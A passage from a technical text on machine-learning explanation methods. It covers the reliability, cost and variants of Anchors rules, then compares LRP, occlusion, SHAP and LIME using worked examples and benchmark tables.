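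Alibi can instead fill each missing patch with that patch's average colour, leaving a coarse mosaic of the original picture. This may help the model repeat its prediction and so make the anchor smaller. Coverage also loses most of its meaning for images because, as Goerke and Lang note, there is no obvious way to tell whether a patch of one photograph is present in another.

David, Keane and Noh (2019), in *GANchors*, argue that the pasted pictures are outliers, so explanations based on them aren't trustworthy. They use a generative adversarial network, whose generator turns random numbers into images resembling its training data. They adjust these numbers until the generated image closely matches the patches in the rule, then put the original patches back and keep the generated pixels everywhere else. Different random starts give different backgrounds.

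This is slow because each sample requires its own search. On handwritten digits split into 15 patches, an explanation took 0.08 minutes on average with pasted images and 34.87 minutes with the first generative version. Changing how the generator normalises its values reduced the generative time to 4.46 minutes. Adding a network that proposes good starting points cut it to 1.62 minutes, about twenty times as long as pasting. The averages come from one picture per digit, with three trials each.

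David and colleagues report that their anchors can be smaller and more precise, but higher precision isn't evidence of a better explanation. A generator given the top half of a 7 will usually draw the rest of a 7, so the classifier will give the same prediction more often even if it hasn't changed. The better argument for the method is that its samples look like digits, which matters if the classifier will only be used on digits.

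### Running time and software

Almost all the time goes into running the model on perturbed inputs. With p features there are at most p rounds, each with at most B · p candidates, so a search has at most B · p² candidates in total. Goerke and Lang give a bound of this form and add that the bandit's sampling usually dominates it. Most searches stop after a few rounds, but a text of 200 words with B = 10 can have close to 2,000 candidates in a single round. Ribeiro and colleagues needed between a few seconds and a few minutes per explanation.

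The original implementation of Anchors is a Python package called anchor. Alibi builds on it and covers tables, text and images. It also includes a parallel version for tables, described in Seldon's *anchor tabular distributed*. A Java implementation with an interface for R handles only tables.

### Reusing earlier rules with MAnchors

Explaining many predictions of the same model repeats much of the search each time. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) avoids some of this repetition. When the method explains an input from scratch, it stores the input with an unfinished rule from the middle of the search that has a precision of about 0.8. Such rules are short and general, so they are more likely than finished rules to suit other inputs.

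For a new input, the method finds the most similar input in its memory. If the two are similar enough, it replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest match in the new input. A stored rule about "best", from a sentence praising a film, might become a rule about "nice" in a sentence praising a person. The method then continues the normal search from this rule, adding conditions until the precision reaches 0.95. If nothing in memory is similar enough, it runs ordinary Anchors and stores the new rule.

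| Model and task | Anchors, seconds | MAnchors, seconds | Speedup | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, income | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11× | 54% |
| Neural network, income | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87× | 51% |
| Boosted trees, income | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76× | 46% |
| Random forest, film reviews | 32.10 | 18.92 | 1.69× | 32% |
| Llama 3 (8B), film reviews | 513.06 | 58.70 | 8.74× | 87% |
| YOLOv8, photographs | 61.34 | 31.91 | 1.92× | 47% |

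The gain is largest on Llama 3, and it matters most there because eight and a half minutes per explanation is too slow for almost any interactive use, while one minute may be acceptable. In further tests on the language model Gemma 2 (2B), the speedup was 4.56× for film reviews and 2.91× for news articles.

The rules get somewhat worse. On Llama 3, the average anchor grew from 4.34 to 5.39 words and its coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. On Gemma's film reviews, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13, a loss of nearly a quarter that Yu and colleagues describe as modest. An adapted rule can include conditions that don't suit the new input, and the search then has to add others to compensate. Yu and colleagues use light sampling to filter out weak conditions, but evidently some remain. They also chose the settings that gave the greatest speedup while keeping these losses within limits, so another dataset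 may need different settings.

The absolute times are hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues use δ = 0.6, which they call the default for Anchors, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.05. By the definition in both papers, δ = 0.6 requires only 40% confidence that a rule reaches the threshold. In the simplified calculation, 10 agreeing samples would then be enough instead of 59. The speedup is probably real, since both methods in the comparison used the same value, but explanations at δ = 0.05 would take longer, and the size of the speedup at that setting is unknown.

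Memory also makes an explanation depend on earlier inputs, so two people who ask about the same prediction at different times can receive different anchors even if the model hasn't changed. This is acceptable for an engineer looking for bugs, but a lender that has to justify its refusals would do better to run the full search for each applicant, with a fixed random seed.

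## Testing whether an Anchors rule holds

Anchors accepts a rule once sampling shows, with confidence 1 − δ, that the rule's precision reaches the threshold. This guarantee covers an average over perturbed inputs, and the model may behave differently on real inputs that satisfy the rule. In the three-feature model of the previous section, for example, a user could certify "a = 1" under one distribution and then apply the rule to inputs from another, where it holds only 75% of the time.

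Precision is an average, so a rule with high precision can also be wrong about an entire group. If people over 65 make up 5% of the perturbed inputs that satisfy a rule, the rule can be wrong about every one of them and still have a precision of 0.95.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well the guarantee holds on real data, using three tabular datasets about income, reoffending after prison and loans. They computed anchors for the rows of a validation set, applied each anchor to a separate test set, and counted how often the model's prediction matched the rule's on the rows that satisfied it. The table gives the average precision and, in brackets, the average share of test rows that satisfied a rule.

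| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6% (10.7%) | 96.2% (9.7%) | 95.6% (7.6%) |
| Reoffending | 95.8% (6.8%) | 94.8% (4.8%) | 93.4% (1.1%) |
| Loans | 99.7% (28.6%) | 99.3% (28.4%) | 96.7% (16.6%) |

Seven of the nine averages reach the 95% target, and the other two miss it by less than two points. This is good evidence that anchors hold about as often as intended on new rows from the same source, although the method had an advantage here because it filled in the free features with values from real rows. The test didn't cover text or images, where perturbed inputs look much less like real ones. The averages also don't show how many individual anchors fall short. If nine anchors in ten held for every row and the tenth held for half of its rows, the average would still be 95%.

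### What Anchors provably selects for text

Another way to test Anchors is to apply it to classifiers so simple that the important words are obvious. Lopardo and colleagues did this mathematically for an exhaustive version of the method, which examines every possible set of words, keeps the shortest sets that reach the threshold, and picks the most precise of those.

The classifiers have two labels and represent a document by TF-IDF, which multiplies each word's count by a weight that is larger for words found in few documents. The perturbation replaces each word outside the rule with the software's default placeholder with probability 1/2. The placeholder isn't in the classifiers' vocabulary, so replacing a word in effect deletes it.

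Under these assumptions, a word that the classifier ignores never appears in the anchor, but the actual software can include one. Lopardo and colleagues set a logistic regression's coefficient for the word "indie" to zero, ran the default code 100 times on one document, and found "indie" in four of the anchors. They suspect the approximate search is the cause, since the exhaustive version cannot include an ignored word.

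The opposite error, leaving out a word that the classifier needs, can happen even with an exhaustive search. Take a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is "very, good", as it should be. Now suppose that the review contains "very" m times. If the rule leaves "very" out, at least one copy survives the random deletions with probability

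1 − 2⁻ᵐ

which is 0.9375 for four copies and 0.969 for five. With five copies, the rule "good" therefore passes the 0.95 threshold by itself, and "very" disappears from the explanation. Over 100 runs, the default software behaved as predicted, with some variation. The rule "good" is correct for perturbed copies of this one review, but a reader who applies it to a review without "very" will be wrong every time.

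For linear classifiers, the analysis predicts which words enter the rule first. Let wⱼ be the amount that word j adds to the score, and suppose that each word occurs once. After random deletion the score is a sum of many independent coin tosses, so it roughly follows a normal distribution:

precision ≈ Φ(mean / standard deviation)

mean = constant + Σ wⱼ (words in the rule) + ½ Σ wⱼ (other words)

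variance = ¼ Σ wⱼ² (other words)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding a word with a positive wⱼ to the rule raises the mean and lowers the variance, and the largest wⱼ does most. Lopardo and colleagues prove that, under this approximation and a mild condition on the constant, the exhaustive search takes the words with the largest positive contributions, in order, until the rule passes the threshold.

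Suppose that "superb" adds 3 to the score, "funny" adds 2, "long" subtracts 1 and "slow" subtracts 2, and that the constant is zero. The score is 2, so the label is positive. Counting all the possible deletions gives these exact precisions:

| Rule | Precision |
|---|---|
| superb | 0.875 |
| funny | 0.75 |
| superb, long | 0.75 |
| superb, funny | 1 |

The anchor is "superb, funny". It excludes words that count against the label because including them makes the rule less precise, so a reader won't learn from the anchor that "slow" nearly changed the result.

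The normal approximation is rough for such a short text, giving 0.95 for "superb" instead of 0.875. The proven limit on its error is also too loose to help much with real documents. Even if all words have the same weight, the limit is 7.15 divided by the square root of the number of distinct words, which is about 0.7 for 100 words and falls to 0.05 only at about 20,000. The case for applying the result to ordinary reviews therefore depends on simulations, in which Lopardo and colleagues found a close fit even for short documents.

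### From linear classifiers to neural networks

A neural network is approximately linear for small changes, so Lopardo and colleagues conjectured that the same ranking works with the derivative of the score in place of the linear coefficient. They trained feed-forward networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers on three sets of reviews, reaching accuracies of around 90%, and ran the default Anchors software ten times on each review labelled positive. They then compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words, dividing the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one. For example, two sets of three words that share two score 0.5.

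| Model | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB | IMDB, probability below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 3 layers | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 10 layers | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 20 layers | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The agreement is moderate overall and better when the model is less sure of its label. When the model is very confident, many different short rules reach the threshold, and the software returns one of them more or less at random. This makes the score low even for logistic regression on IMDB, where the theory applies directly.

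For words that occur once, the predicted ranking matches that of gradient times input. On ReLU networks, LRP's basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, so an anchor for an uncertain prediction tends to contain the words that the basic rule would score as most relevant, even though Anchors doesn't use the network's internals.

These networks receive word counts and ignore word order, so the result may not hold for language models, in which the effect of "not" depends on what follows it. It does seem to hold when the text is perturbed differently. When the gaps were filled with words from a language model instead of a placeholder, the agreement for the 3-layer network on 50 restaurant reviews was 0.83, though the anchors were longer and took ten times as long to compute.

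### Checking every input by logic

A rule is a logically sufficient explanation if every possible input that satisfies it receives the original prediction. It is minimal if dropping any condition would make it insufficient. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested anchors against this standard. They translated boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, into logical formulas, then used an automated solver to check whether any input satisfied the anchor but received a different label.

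One example is a simple model that sorts animals into classes. It labels a pit viper "reptile", and the anchor for that label is "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad also meets all four conditions, but the model labels it "amphibian". The toad was in the original dataset, so it wasn't an artificial input.

The solver can also build a logically sufficient rule. It starts with all the input's features and tries removing them one at a time, leaving a feature out only if the prediction provably stays the same without it. For the pit viper, this gives "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, a tail". The rule has six conditions, more than the anchor, but every animal the model can represent that meets them gets the same prediction.

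Ignatiev and colleagues ran the test on five datasets with boosted trees from the XGBoost library. On two datasets, more than 99% of the anchors had at least one counterexample, and on two others more than 80% did. An anchor can also fail by including a condition that the solver proves unnecessary.

Anchors doesn't guarantee that a rule always holds, so these figures are less damaging than they look. A precision threshold of 0.95 explicitly allows exceptions, but a rule fails the logical test if it has even one. If a rule leaves 30 yes-or-no features free, more than a billion inputs satisfy it. If one of them has a different label, the rule is logically insufficient, although its precision is almost exactly 1. The test therefore shows that an anchor that fails it can't be read as a strict "if-then" statement, but it doesn't measure how often that reading would be wrong.

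Counting the exceptions to a rule would be more informative than checking whether one exists. In the three-feature model, four inputs satisfy the rule "a = 1", and one of them gets a different prediction. But a plain count includes inputs that never occur, such as a husband recorded as female. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proposes counting only the exceptions that a separate test accepts as belonging to the data distribution. This is fairer to Anchors, but the result then depends on the test, much as precision depends on the perturbation distribution.

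The other difficulty is computing time. The solver needs the complete model as a formula, and each problem it solves belongs to a class with no known method that is fast in all cases. This was manageable for boosted trees, where Ignatiev and colleagues report running times comparable to those of Anchors, but they found that neural networks needed far more computation. Each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations, and a proof has to rule out counterexamples in every combination the rule permits. For a large network, a rule with 95% precision on samples may be the best available explanation.

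### Reasoning about a simpler stand-in

Some tools avoid this testing by reasoning exactly about a model that imitates the original. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) does this for tables with a decision tree, which can be the model under study or a surrogate trained to copy a neural network's predictions. The explanation is the path from the tree's root to the leaf that the input reaches, and the tree gives the same prediction for every input that follows that path. The network may predict differently where the surrogate doesn't copy it accurately, so the user has to test the surrogate instead of the rule.

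REASONX can also express rules that Anchors cannot. In an example from State and colleagues, a cup of water stands in a room at temperature T₁, and a heater adds T₂. The water is liquid if

0 < T₁ + T₂ < 100

Anchors uses a separate range for each feature, so it can only describe rectangles inside this diagonal band. A rule such as "T₁ between −15 and −5, and T₂ between 16 and 30" is correct but leaves out most of the cases where the water is liquid.

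Anchors returns one rule for the prediction it explains, whereas REASONX can search for a similar input with a different prediction. The user can add constraints to this search, for example that age may not decrease. Such a search would help to find realistic counterexamples to an anchor, provided that the user then runs the original model on any input found with the tree.

### Anchors that contradict each other

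Two anchors computed for different inputs can both apply to a third input but predict different labels for it. The model gives that input only one label, so at least one of the rules is wrong about it. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this possible but unlikely, partly because each rule has high precision. They also pointed out that their procedure for choosing which anchors to show a user favours rules that overlap little.

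Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, measured how often Anchors rules contradict each other. They repeated the original experiments on the same three datasets with four types of model and computed anchors for the whole validation set. For each pair of rules with different predictions, they used a solver to check whether one input could satisfy both. They found contradictory pairs in all twelve combinations of dataset and model. The table shows the share of contradictory pairs among all pairs with different predictions.

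| Model | Reoffending | Loans | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.52% | 1.07% | 3.61% |
| Boosted trees | 0.31% | 2.47% | 4.03% |
| Random forest | 0.25% | 1.18% | 3.27% |
| Logistic regression | 7.81% | 9.38% | 7.86% |

Even a small percentage of contradictory pairs can affect most rules. For the neural network trained on incomes, 3.61% amounts to 3,212 contradictory pairs among 597 rules, so the average rule contradicts about eleven others. On the other two datasets, the average rule for the neural network contradicts just under one other.

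High precision limits how much data can fall where contradictory rules overlap, but it can't prevent overlap. Suppose two contradictory rules each have a precision of 0.95 and a coverage of 0.10 under the same distribution. Each rule is wrong on 5% of the inputs it covers, or 0.5% of all inputs. At least one of the rules must be wrong on each input in the overlap, so the overlap can contain at most 1% of all inputs.

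The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Ribeiro and colleagues were writing about inputs that a user would actually meet, while Siala and colleagues looked for any logically possible input. The solver used by Siala and colleagues excluded inputs that gave one feature inconsistent values, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30. But it allowed unlikely combinations of different features, so some of the contradictions may involve people who could not exist. It is not known how often real inputs fall under two contradictory anchors, but counting them in a test set would be simple.

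Siala and colleagues suggest that more accurate models have a smaller share of contradictory pairs. Their results for loans don't fit this well, because logistic regression had the second-highest test accuracy of the four models but by far the largest share. Broad rules overlap more easily than narrow ones, which may explain part of the pattern. A collection of anchors should not serve as a summary of a model until someone has checked it for contradictions. When contradictions turn up, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend alerting the user, investigating the case and perhaps raising the precision threshold.

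### Long rules and interchangeable rules

An anchor becomes long when the prediction is close to changing. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man to whom a model gives a probability of only 0.57 of earning more than $50,000. His anchor has nine conditions, covering his age range, education, marital status, occupation, relationship, race, sex, country and low capital loss. The dataset has only twelve features, so the rule describes hardly anyone else. They accept that it reveals little except that the prediction was close, and suggest that LIME's weights may be more useful in such cases. Predictions of very rare classes can have the same problem.

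Long rules are not unusual. In experiments by Siala and colleagues, the longest anchor for each neural network had 14 to 17 conditions.

A confident prediction causes a different problem, which a small example makes clear. Suppose that a classifier labels a review positive if it contains at least three words of praise, and that the perturbation deletes each word outside the rule with probability 1/2. If a review contains exactly three such words, losing any of them changes the label, so the anchor has to include all three. If a review contains eight, the precision depends only on how many of them the rule keeps:

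| Words of praise in the rule | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 |
| 1 | 0.938 |
| 2 | 0.984 |
| 3 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.95, any two of the eight words form an anchor, so there are 28 equally good anchors. The software returns one of them, and another run may return a different one. Both are correct, but a reader who sees only one might conclude that its two words are special.

The threshold also changes the explanation. The same review has a one-word anchor at a threshold of 0.90, a two-word anchor at 0.95 and a three-word anchor at 0.99. Only the strictest threshold shows that the classifier requires three words. In the earlier example, "very" drops out of the anchor at four occurrences with a threshold of 0.90, but not until seven with a threshold of 0.99.

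Lopardo and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimated precisions don't change the result of an exhaustive search, but only if one rule is clearly better than the others. At the usual threshold, the best rule must have a precision of at least 0.9875, and every other qualifying rule of the same length must have a precision of at most 0.9625. The 28 tied pairs don't meet this condition.

In practice, how much the anchors vary depends on the length of the text. On restaurant reviews, which average 11 words, the anchors for a 10-layer network matched the predicted words equally well in all ten runs for half of the reviews. Lopardo and colleagues compared the default software with an exhaustive search that estimates precision from samples. For logistic regression, the overlap between the two anchors was 0.90 on restaurant reviews but 0.71 on Yelp reviews, which average 133 words. For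 models that follow a simple rule or a single decision tree, the two searches always agreed.

Much less is known about the other settings. Ribeiro and colleagues left the effects of the beam width, the tolerance ε and the confidence parameter δ to future work. Yu and colleagues tested sensitivity only to the two thresholds that MAnchors adds. Anyone who publishes an anchor should therefore report all of these values and the perturbation distribution.

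### Checking an anchor before relying on it

Running the search again with different random seeds shows whether the anchor is one of many. At the speeds Yu and colleagues measured, ten runs take a few seconds for a small neural network but almost an hour and a half for Llama 3 (8B). If the runs return different anchors, each may still be correct, but the user should report several of them, or raise the threshold and see whether the runs begin to return the same one.

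The precision estimated during the search is usually a little too high, because the search favours rules that happened to do well in its samples. Drawing a fresh set of samples for the finished rule removes this bias. A harder test uses real inputs that were not used in the search. The user runs the model on the inputs that satisfy the rule and counts how often the prediction matches the one being explained, which doesn't require correct labels.

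Testing a narrow rule takes a lot of data. As the previous section showed, certifying a precision of 0.95 takes 59 agreeing inputs even if none disagrees. The loan network's anchors covered 16.6% of the rows on average, so about 360 rows should contain that many. The reoffending network's anchors covered only 1.1%, so the user would need more than 5,000 rows. With 1,000 rows, about 11 would satisfy the rule, and if all 11 agreed, the user could conclude only that the precision is probably above 0.76.

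A user can test how far a rule extends by keeping it fixed and estimating its precision again under a different perturbation distribution. Running the search again would return a new rule and leave the old one untested. For text, a user can take an anchor found with placeholders and measure its precision when a language model fills the gaps instead. A sharp fall in precision indicates that the rule depends on how the software removes words.

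The last check is to look for counterexamples, starting with inputs in the dataset that satisfy the rule but have a different prediction, as the toad did. If there are none, the user can change the free features one at a time, each time making the change that lowers the score most, until the prediction changes. This finds failures that random sampling rarely hits. In the review with five copies of "very", random deletion removes all five in only 3% of samples, but a directed search will delete them one by one and change the label. For boosted trees, a solver can determine whether any counterexample exists.

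A counterexample matters only if such an input could occur. If it could, the user can add a condition that excludes it and measure the longer rule's precision and coverage. If the longer rule covers almost nothing, the prediction probably has no short explanation of this kind.

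## Comparing both methods with LIME, SHAP and occlusion

LRP, Anchors, LIME, SHAP and occlusion can each describe a network correctly and still give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of a prediction was below 0.5. The two-input network from the section on computing LRP is small enough to show where such differences come from.

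### One network, four model runs

The network computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) and y = 2h₁ − h₂. The input is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2. If zero stands for a missing input, there are only four cases to run:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing x₁ lowers the output from 5 to 4, and removing x₂ lowers it from 5 to 0, so occlusion gives scores of 1 and 5.

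SHAP averages each input's effect over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Adding x₁ changes the output by 0 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, which averages to 0.5. Adding x₂ changes it by 4 if it comes first and by 5 if it comes second, which averages to 4.5. LIME gives the same two numbers if it weights all four runs equally.

Anchors needs a class, so suppose the label is "high" when the output is above 3. Suppose also that the perturbation either keeps each input or sets it to zero, with equal probability. The rule "x₁ = 1" allows outputs of 5 and 0, so its precision is 0.5, no better than the empty rule's. The rule "x₂ = 2" allows outputs of 5 and 4, which are both high, so its precision is 1 and it is the anchor.

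| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (basic rule) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| LIME (all runs weighted equally) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Anchors | not in the rule | in the rule | – |

Only LRP gives x₁ a score of exactly zero, because the two effects of x₁ cancel at the original input. If x₁ falls towards zero, h₂ switches off at 0.5. The effects then no longer cancel and the output drops, which LRP's basic rule does not reflect.

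The anchor leaves out x₁ for a different reason: an output of 4 still counts as high. If "high" meant above 4.5, the anchor would need both inputs, while LRP's scores would stay the same.

### What stands in for a missing input

The scores from occlusion and SHAP also depend on the choice of zero to stand for a missing input. If we use 0.5 instead, removing x₁ leaves the output at 5, because h₂ has only just reached zero, and removing x₂ lowers the output to 1.25. Both methods then give x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 3.75, so neither shows the effect that LRP missed.

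Many SHAP users fill in missing inputs from data, which raises another choice. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a marginal version, which draws the missing inputs without regard to the known ones, from a conditional version, which draws only values that occur together with them. The two agree only if the inputs are independent. Suppose half the rows in the data are (1, 2) and half are (0, 0). SHAP then explains the difference between the output of 5 and the average output of 2.5:

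| Missing inputs in SHAP | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Set to 0.5 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Drawn from the data, marginal | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Drawn from the data, conditional | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

In the conditional version, the two inputs share the credit equally because each can be worked out from the other. This version measures what an input reveals about the prediction, so it can give credit to an input that the network doesn't use. The marginal version is therefore better for finding out which inputs the network uses.

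### Requirements and costs

| Method | Access needed | Passes through the model | Random | Replacement value or distribution | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | Weights and neuron values | One forward, one backward | No | None, but needs a propagation rule for each layer | A signed number per input and neuron |
| Occlusion | Output score | One per feature or patch, plus one | Only if the replacement is | A replacement value | A signed number per feature or patch |
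| SHAP | Output score | 2ⁿ for n features, or a sample of these | If sampled | A value or a distribution | Signed numbers that add up to the change from a baseline |
| LIME | Output score | One per altered copy | Yes | A replacement value and a distance weighting | Coefficients of a linear model |
| Anchors | Predicted label | Often hundreds or thousands | Yes | A distribution | A rule with its precision and coverage |

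LRP needs the model's weights, so it can't explain a model that a company offers only through a web service. The other methods can, and Anchors doesn't even need the model's score.

Where LRP does apply, it is much faster. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports running times on a graphics processor, in explanations per second:

| Network | LRP | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
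|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 204.1 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 188.7 | 8.7 | 4.0 |

At these speeds, explaining VGG-16's predictions for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about four minutes with LRP and almost six hours with occlusion. An LRP explanation takes about as long as three ordinary runs of the network. The occlusion test moved a 32-by-32-pixel patch across each image in steps of 16 pixels, so a 224-by-224-pixel image needs 169 runs. Halving the step raises this to 625.

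The size of the patch affects the explanation as well as the amount of computation. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes, the scores concentrated on the main subject only with the larger squares.

### No list of scores can predict every removal

Ancona and colleagues also proposed a test for attribution methods called sensitivity-n. A method passes for a given n if, for every set S of n features, the attributions add up to the fall in output when all the features in S become zero:

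Σ Rᵢ (features in S) = f(x) − f(x with S set to zero)

In the two-input network, n = 1 requires scores of 1 and 5, which add up to 6, but n = 2 requires a total of 5, so no pair of scores meets both requirements. Occlusion passes for n = 1 by definition but fails for n = 2, while LRP and SHAP pass only for n = 2. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they studied can pass for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

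Ancona and colleagues then measured how close each method came to passing. For a thousand inputs per dataset, they set random groups of features to zero and correlated the fall in output with the sum of those features' attributions. Occlusion was best at identifying the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily in every experiment as the groups grew. For larger groups, they recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP.

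A pixel-removal test on one digit classifier shows the same pattern. Removing pixels in the order given by occlusion changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the order given by integrated gradients changed it more. This is probably because changing a single pixel in a blank area hardly affects the output, while changing many of them together does.

Ancona and colleagues tested only LRP's epsilon rule. On Inception V3, a deep image classifier, all the methods that use a backward pass were poor at predicting even the sign of a feature's effect. The gamma rule and composites were designed to reduce this kind of noise, so the result is weak evidence of how well they work.

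### LRP against occlusion on text

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on LSTMs. These networks process a text one word at a time and multiply their internal signals by gates, which are neurons with values between 0 and 1 that control what the network keeps in memory. LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance between the signal and the gate. One version gives it all to the signal, and another splits it equally.

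The first experiment used arithmetic, where the correct explanation is known. Each sequence contained two marked numbers, and the network had to subtract the later one from the earlier one and ignore the rest. A good explanation should therefore give the earlier number a score that rises with its value, the later number a score that falls with its value, and all other numbers a score of zero. The table shows averages over 50 networks.

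| Method | Correlation with the earlier number | Correlation with the later number | Share of attribution on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal explanation | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| LRP, all to the signal | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| LRP, equal split | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |

Occlusion put three quarters of its attribution on numbers that the network was supposed to ignore. Arras and colleagues suggest that this happened because the networks were trained only on sequences with two marked numbers and responded erratically when one was missing. Occlusion accurately measured how the networks handled incomplete sequences, but this poorly reflected how they handled complete ones. When the task was to add the numbers instead, occlusion was almost perfect.

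For the LSTM, LRP's equal split did worse than occlusion on both correlations. AttnLRP later used an equal split for products in transformers, where it performed well. The LSTM result doesn't count directly against AttnLRP, because gates differ from attention weights, but it shows that a rule for products needs testing on each type of network.

In the second experiment, Arras and colleagues deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 film review sentences and measured the change in accuracy. They scaled the results so that a random deletion order scores 0 and occlusion of the correct class's probability scores 100.

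| Method | Most relevant words first, from correct predictions | Least relevant words first, from wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, logit | 96 | 50 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |

With a suitable rule, LRP matches occlusion of the logit in both columns and needs fewer passes through the network. Most of the gap in the right-hand column seems to come from the choice of output to explain. To correct a wrong prediction, a deletion has to help the true class more than the others, and a probability, unlike a single logit, takes the other classes into account.

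*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports a similar result for deleting the most relevant words. LRP and occlusion performed equally well, gradient times input did worse, and the other LRP versions were close to random. Ancona and colleagues had found LRP less successful on an LSTM, but Arras and colleagues call that result inconclusive because it used ordinary gradients for the products, which breaks conservation.

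### LRP against SHAP and integrated gradients on images

Shapley values are a demanding benchmark because they account for many combinations of missing features. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) compares them with LRP by removing patches from ImageNet photographs. The test used 5,000 photographs for LRP but only 500 of them for Shapley values, which are slow to estimate.

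LRP scored about the same as the Shapley values on one version of VGG-16, slightly worse on another, and better on NFNet-F0, a more recent network. LRP and the Shapley values both beat gradient times input and integrated gradients on all three networks. For NFNet-F0, the researchers tried five values of LRP's γ and chose the one that scored best on this kind of test, which may explain some of its lead. Even so, LRP comes close to the Shapley values with a small fraction of the computation.

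A removal test in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* shows that a method can do well for a questionable reason. Deleting pixels in the order ranked by integrated gradients lowered the network's score fastest at the start, but then the decline stalled. On a photograph of a dog, most of the score had gone after the first 10% of the pixels were deleted, yet the dog still looked almost intact. The network was very sensitive to those pixels, so deleting them worked like an adversarial attack. Following the rankings from occlusion and LRP removed the visible evidence more steadily.

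### The way of removing pixels changes the ranking

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) show in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* how easily the winner of a removal test can change with what fills the removed patches. They ranked three methods, including saliency, which uses the size of the gradient. They did this once with patches filled by parts of a random training picture and once with patches filled by a diffusion model, an image generator that continues the surrounding scene.

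| Place | Training picture, most relevant first | Training picture, least relevant first | Diffusion model, most relevant first | Diffusion model, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Saliency |

LRP ranks first or second in every test, while integrated gradients ranks either first or last. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could therefore publish a ranking of the three methods that another test contradicts.

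Blücher and colleagues compared replacements by removing patches in random order and recording how much probability the model still gave the original class. This score varied most with the choice of replacement (a typical variation of 0.188), then with the number of patches (0.074), the model (0.055) and the shape of the patches (0.037).

The model matters partly because of how it was trained. When patches of a picture were filled with an average colour, a ResNet-50 trained on heavily altered pictures still recognised the object because it had learned to ignore such patches. Another network with the same design quickly stopped recognising it.

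The random-order score also explains why the two removal orders disagree. If replacing patches quickly degrades the image, even random deletions make the score drop sharply, so a good ranking can beat random order only slightly when the most relevant patches are removed first, but by much more when they are removed last. Blücher and colleagues therefore use the area between the curves for the two orders, which cancels the random baseline. They report that this gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing features.

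Picard and colleagues tried the combined measure with more attribution methods and replacements, and found that its rankings still changed somewhat. They also proved that the problem arises even in linear models. For example, if f = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 5, setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 3 for x₁ and by 5 for x₂. This makes x₂ more important, which matches the rankings from gradient times input, occlusion and LRP. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by an average of 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. This makes x₁ more important, which matches the ranking from the plain gradient. Neither result is wrong, because the two tests measure the effects of different changes to the input.

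The reverse test starts from a fully replaced picture and restores the most relevant pixels first. Picard and colleagues found that its rankings depended much less on the replacement, but 80% of the score came from stages when the picture was still very unlike the training data. They suspect that the test mainly rewards methods that quickly make the picture resemble the training data, so its stability is not a good reason to trust it.

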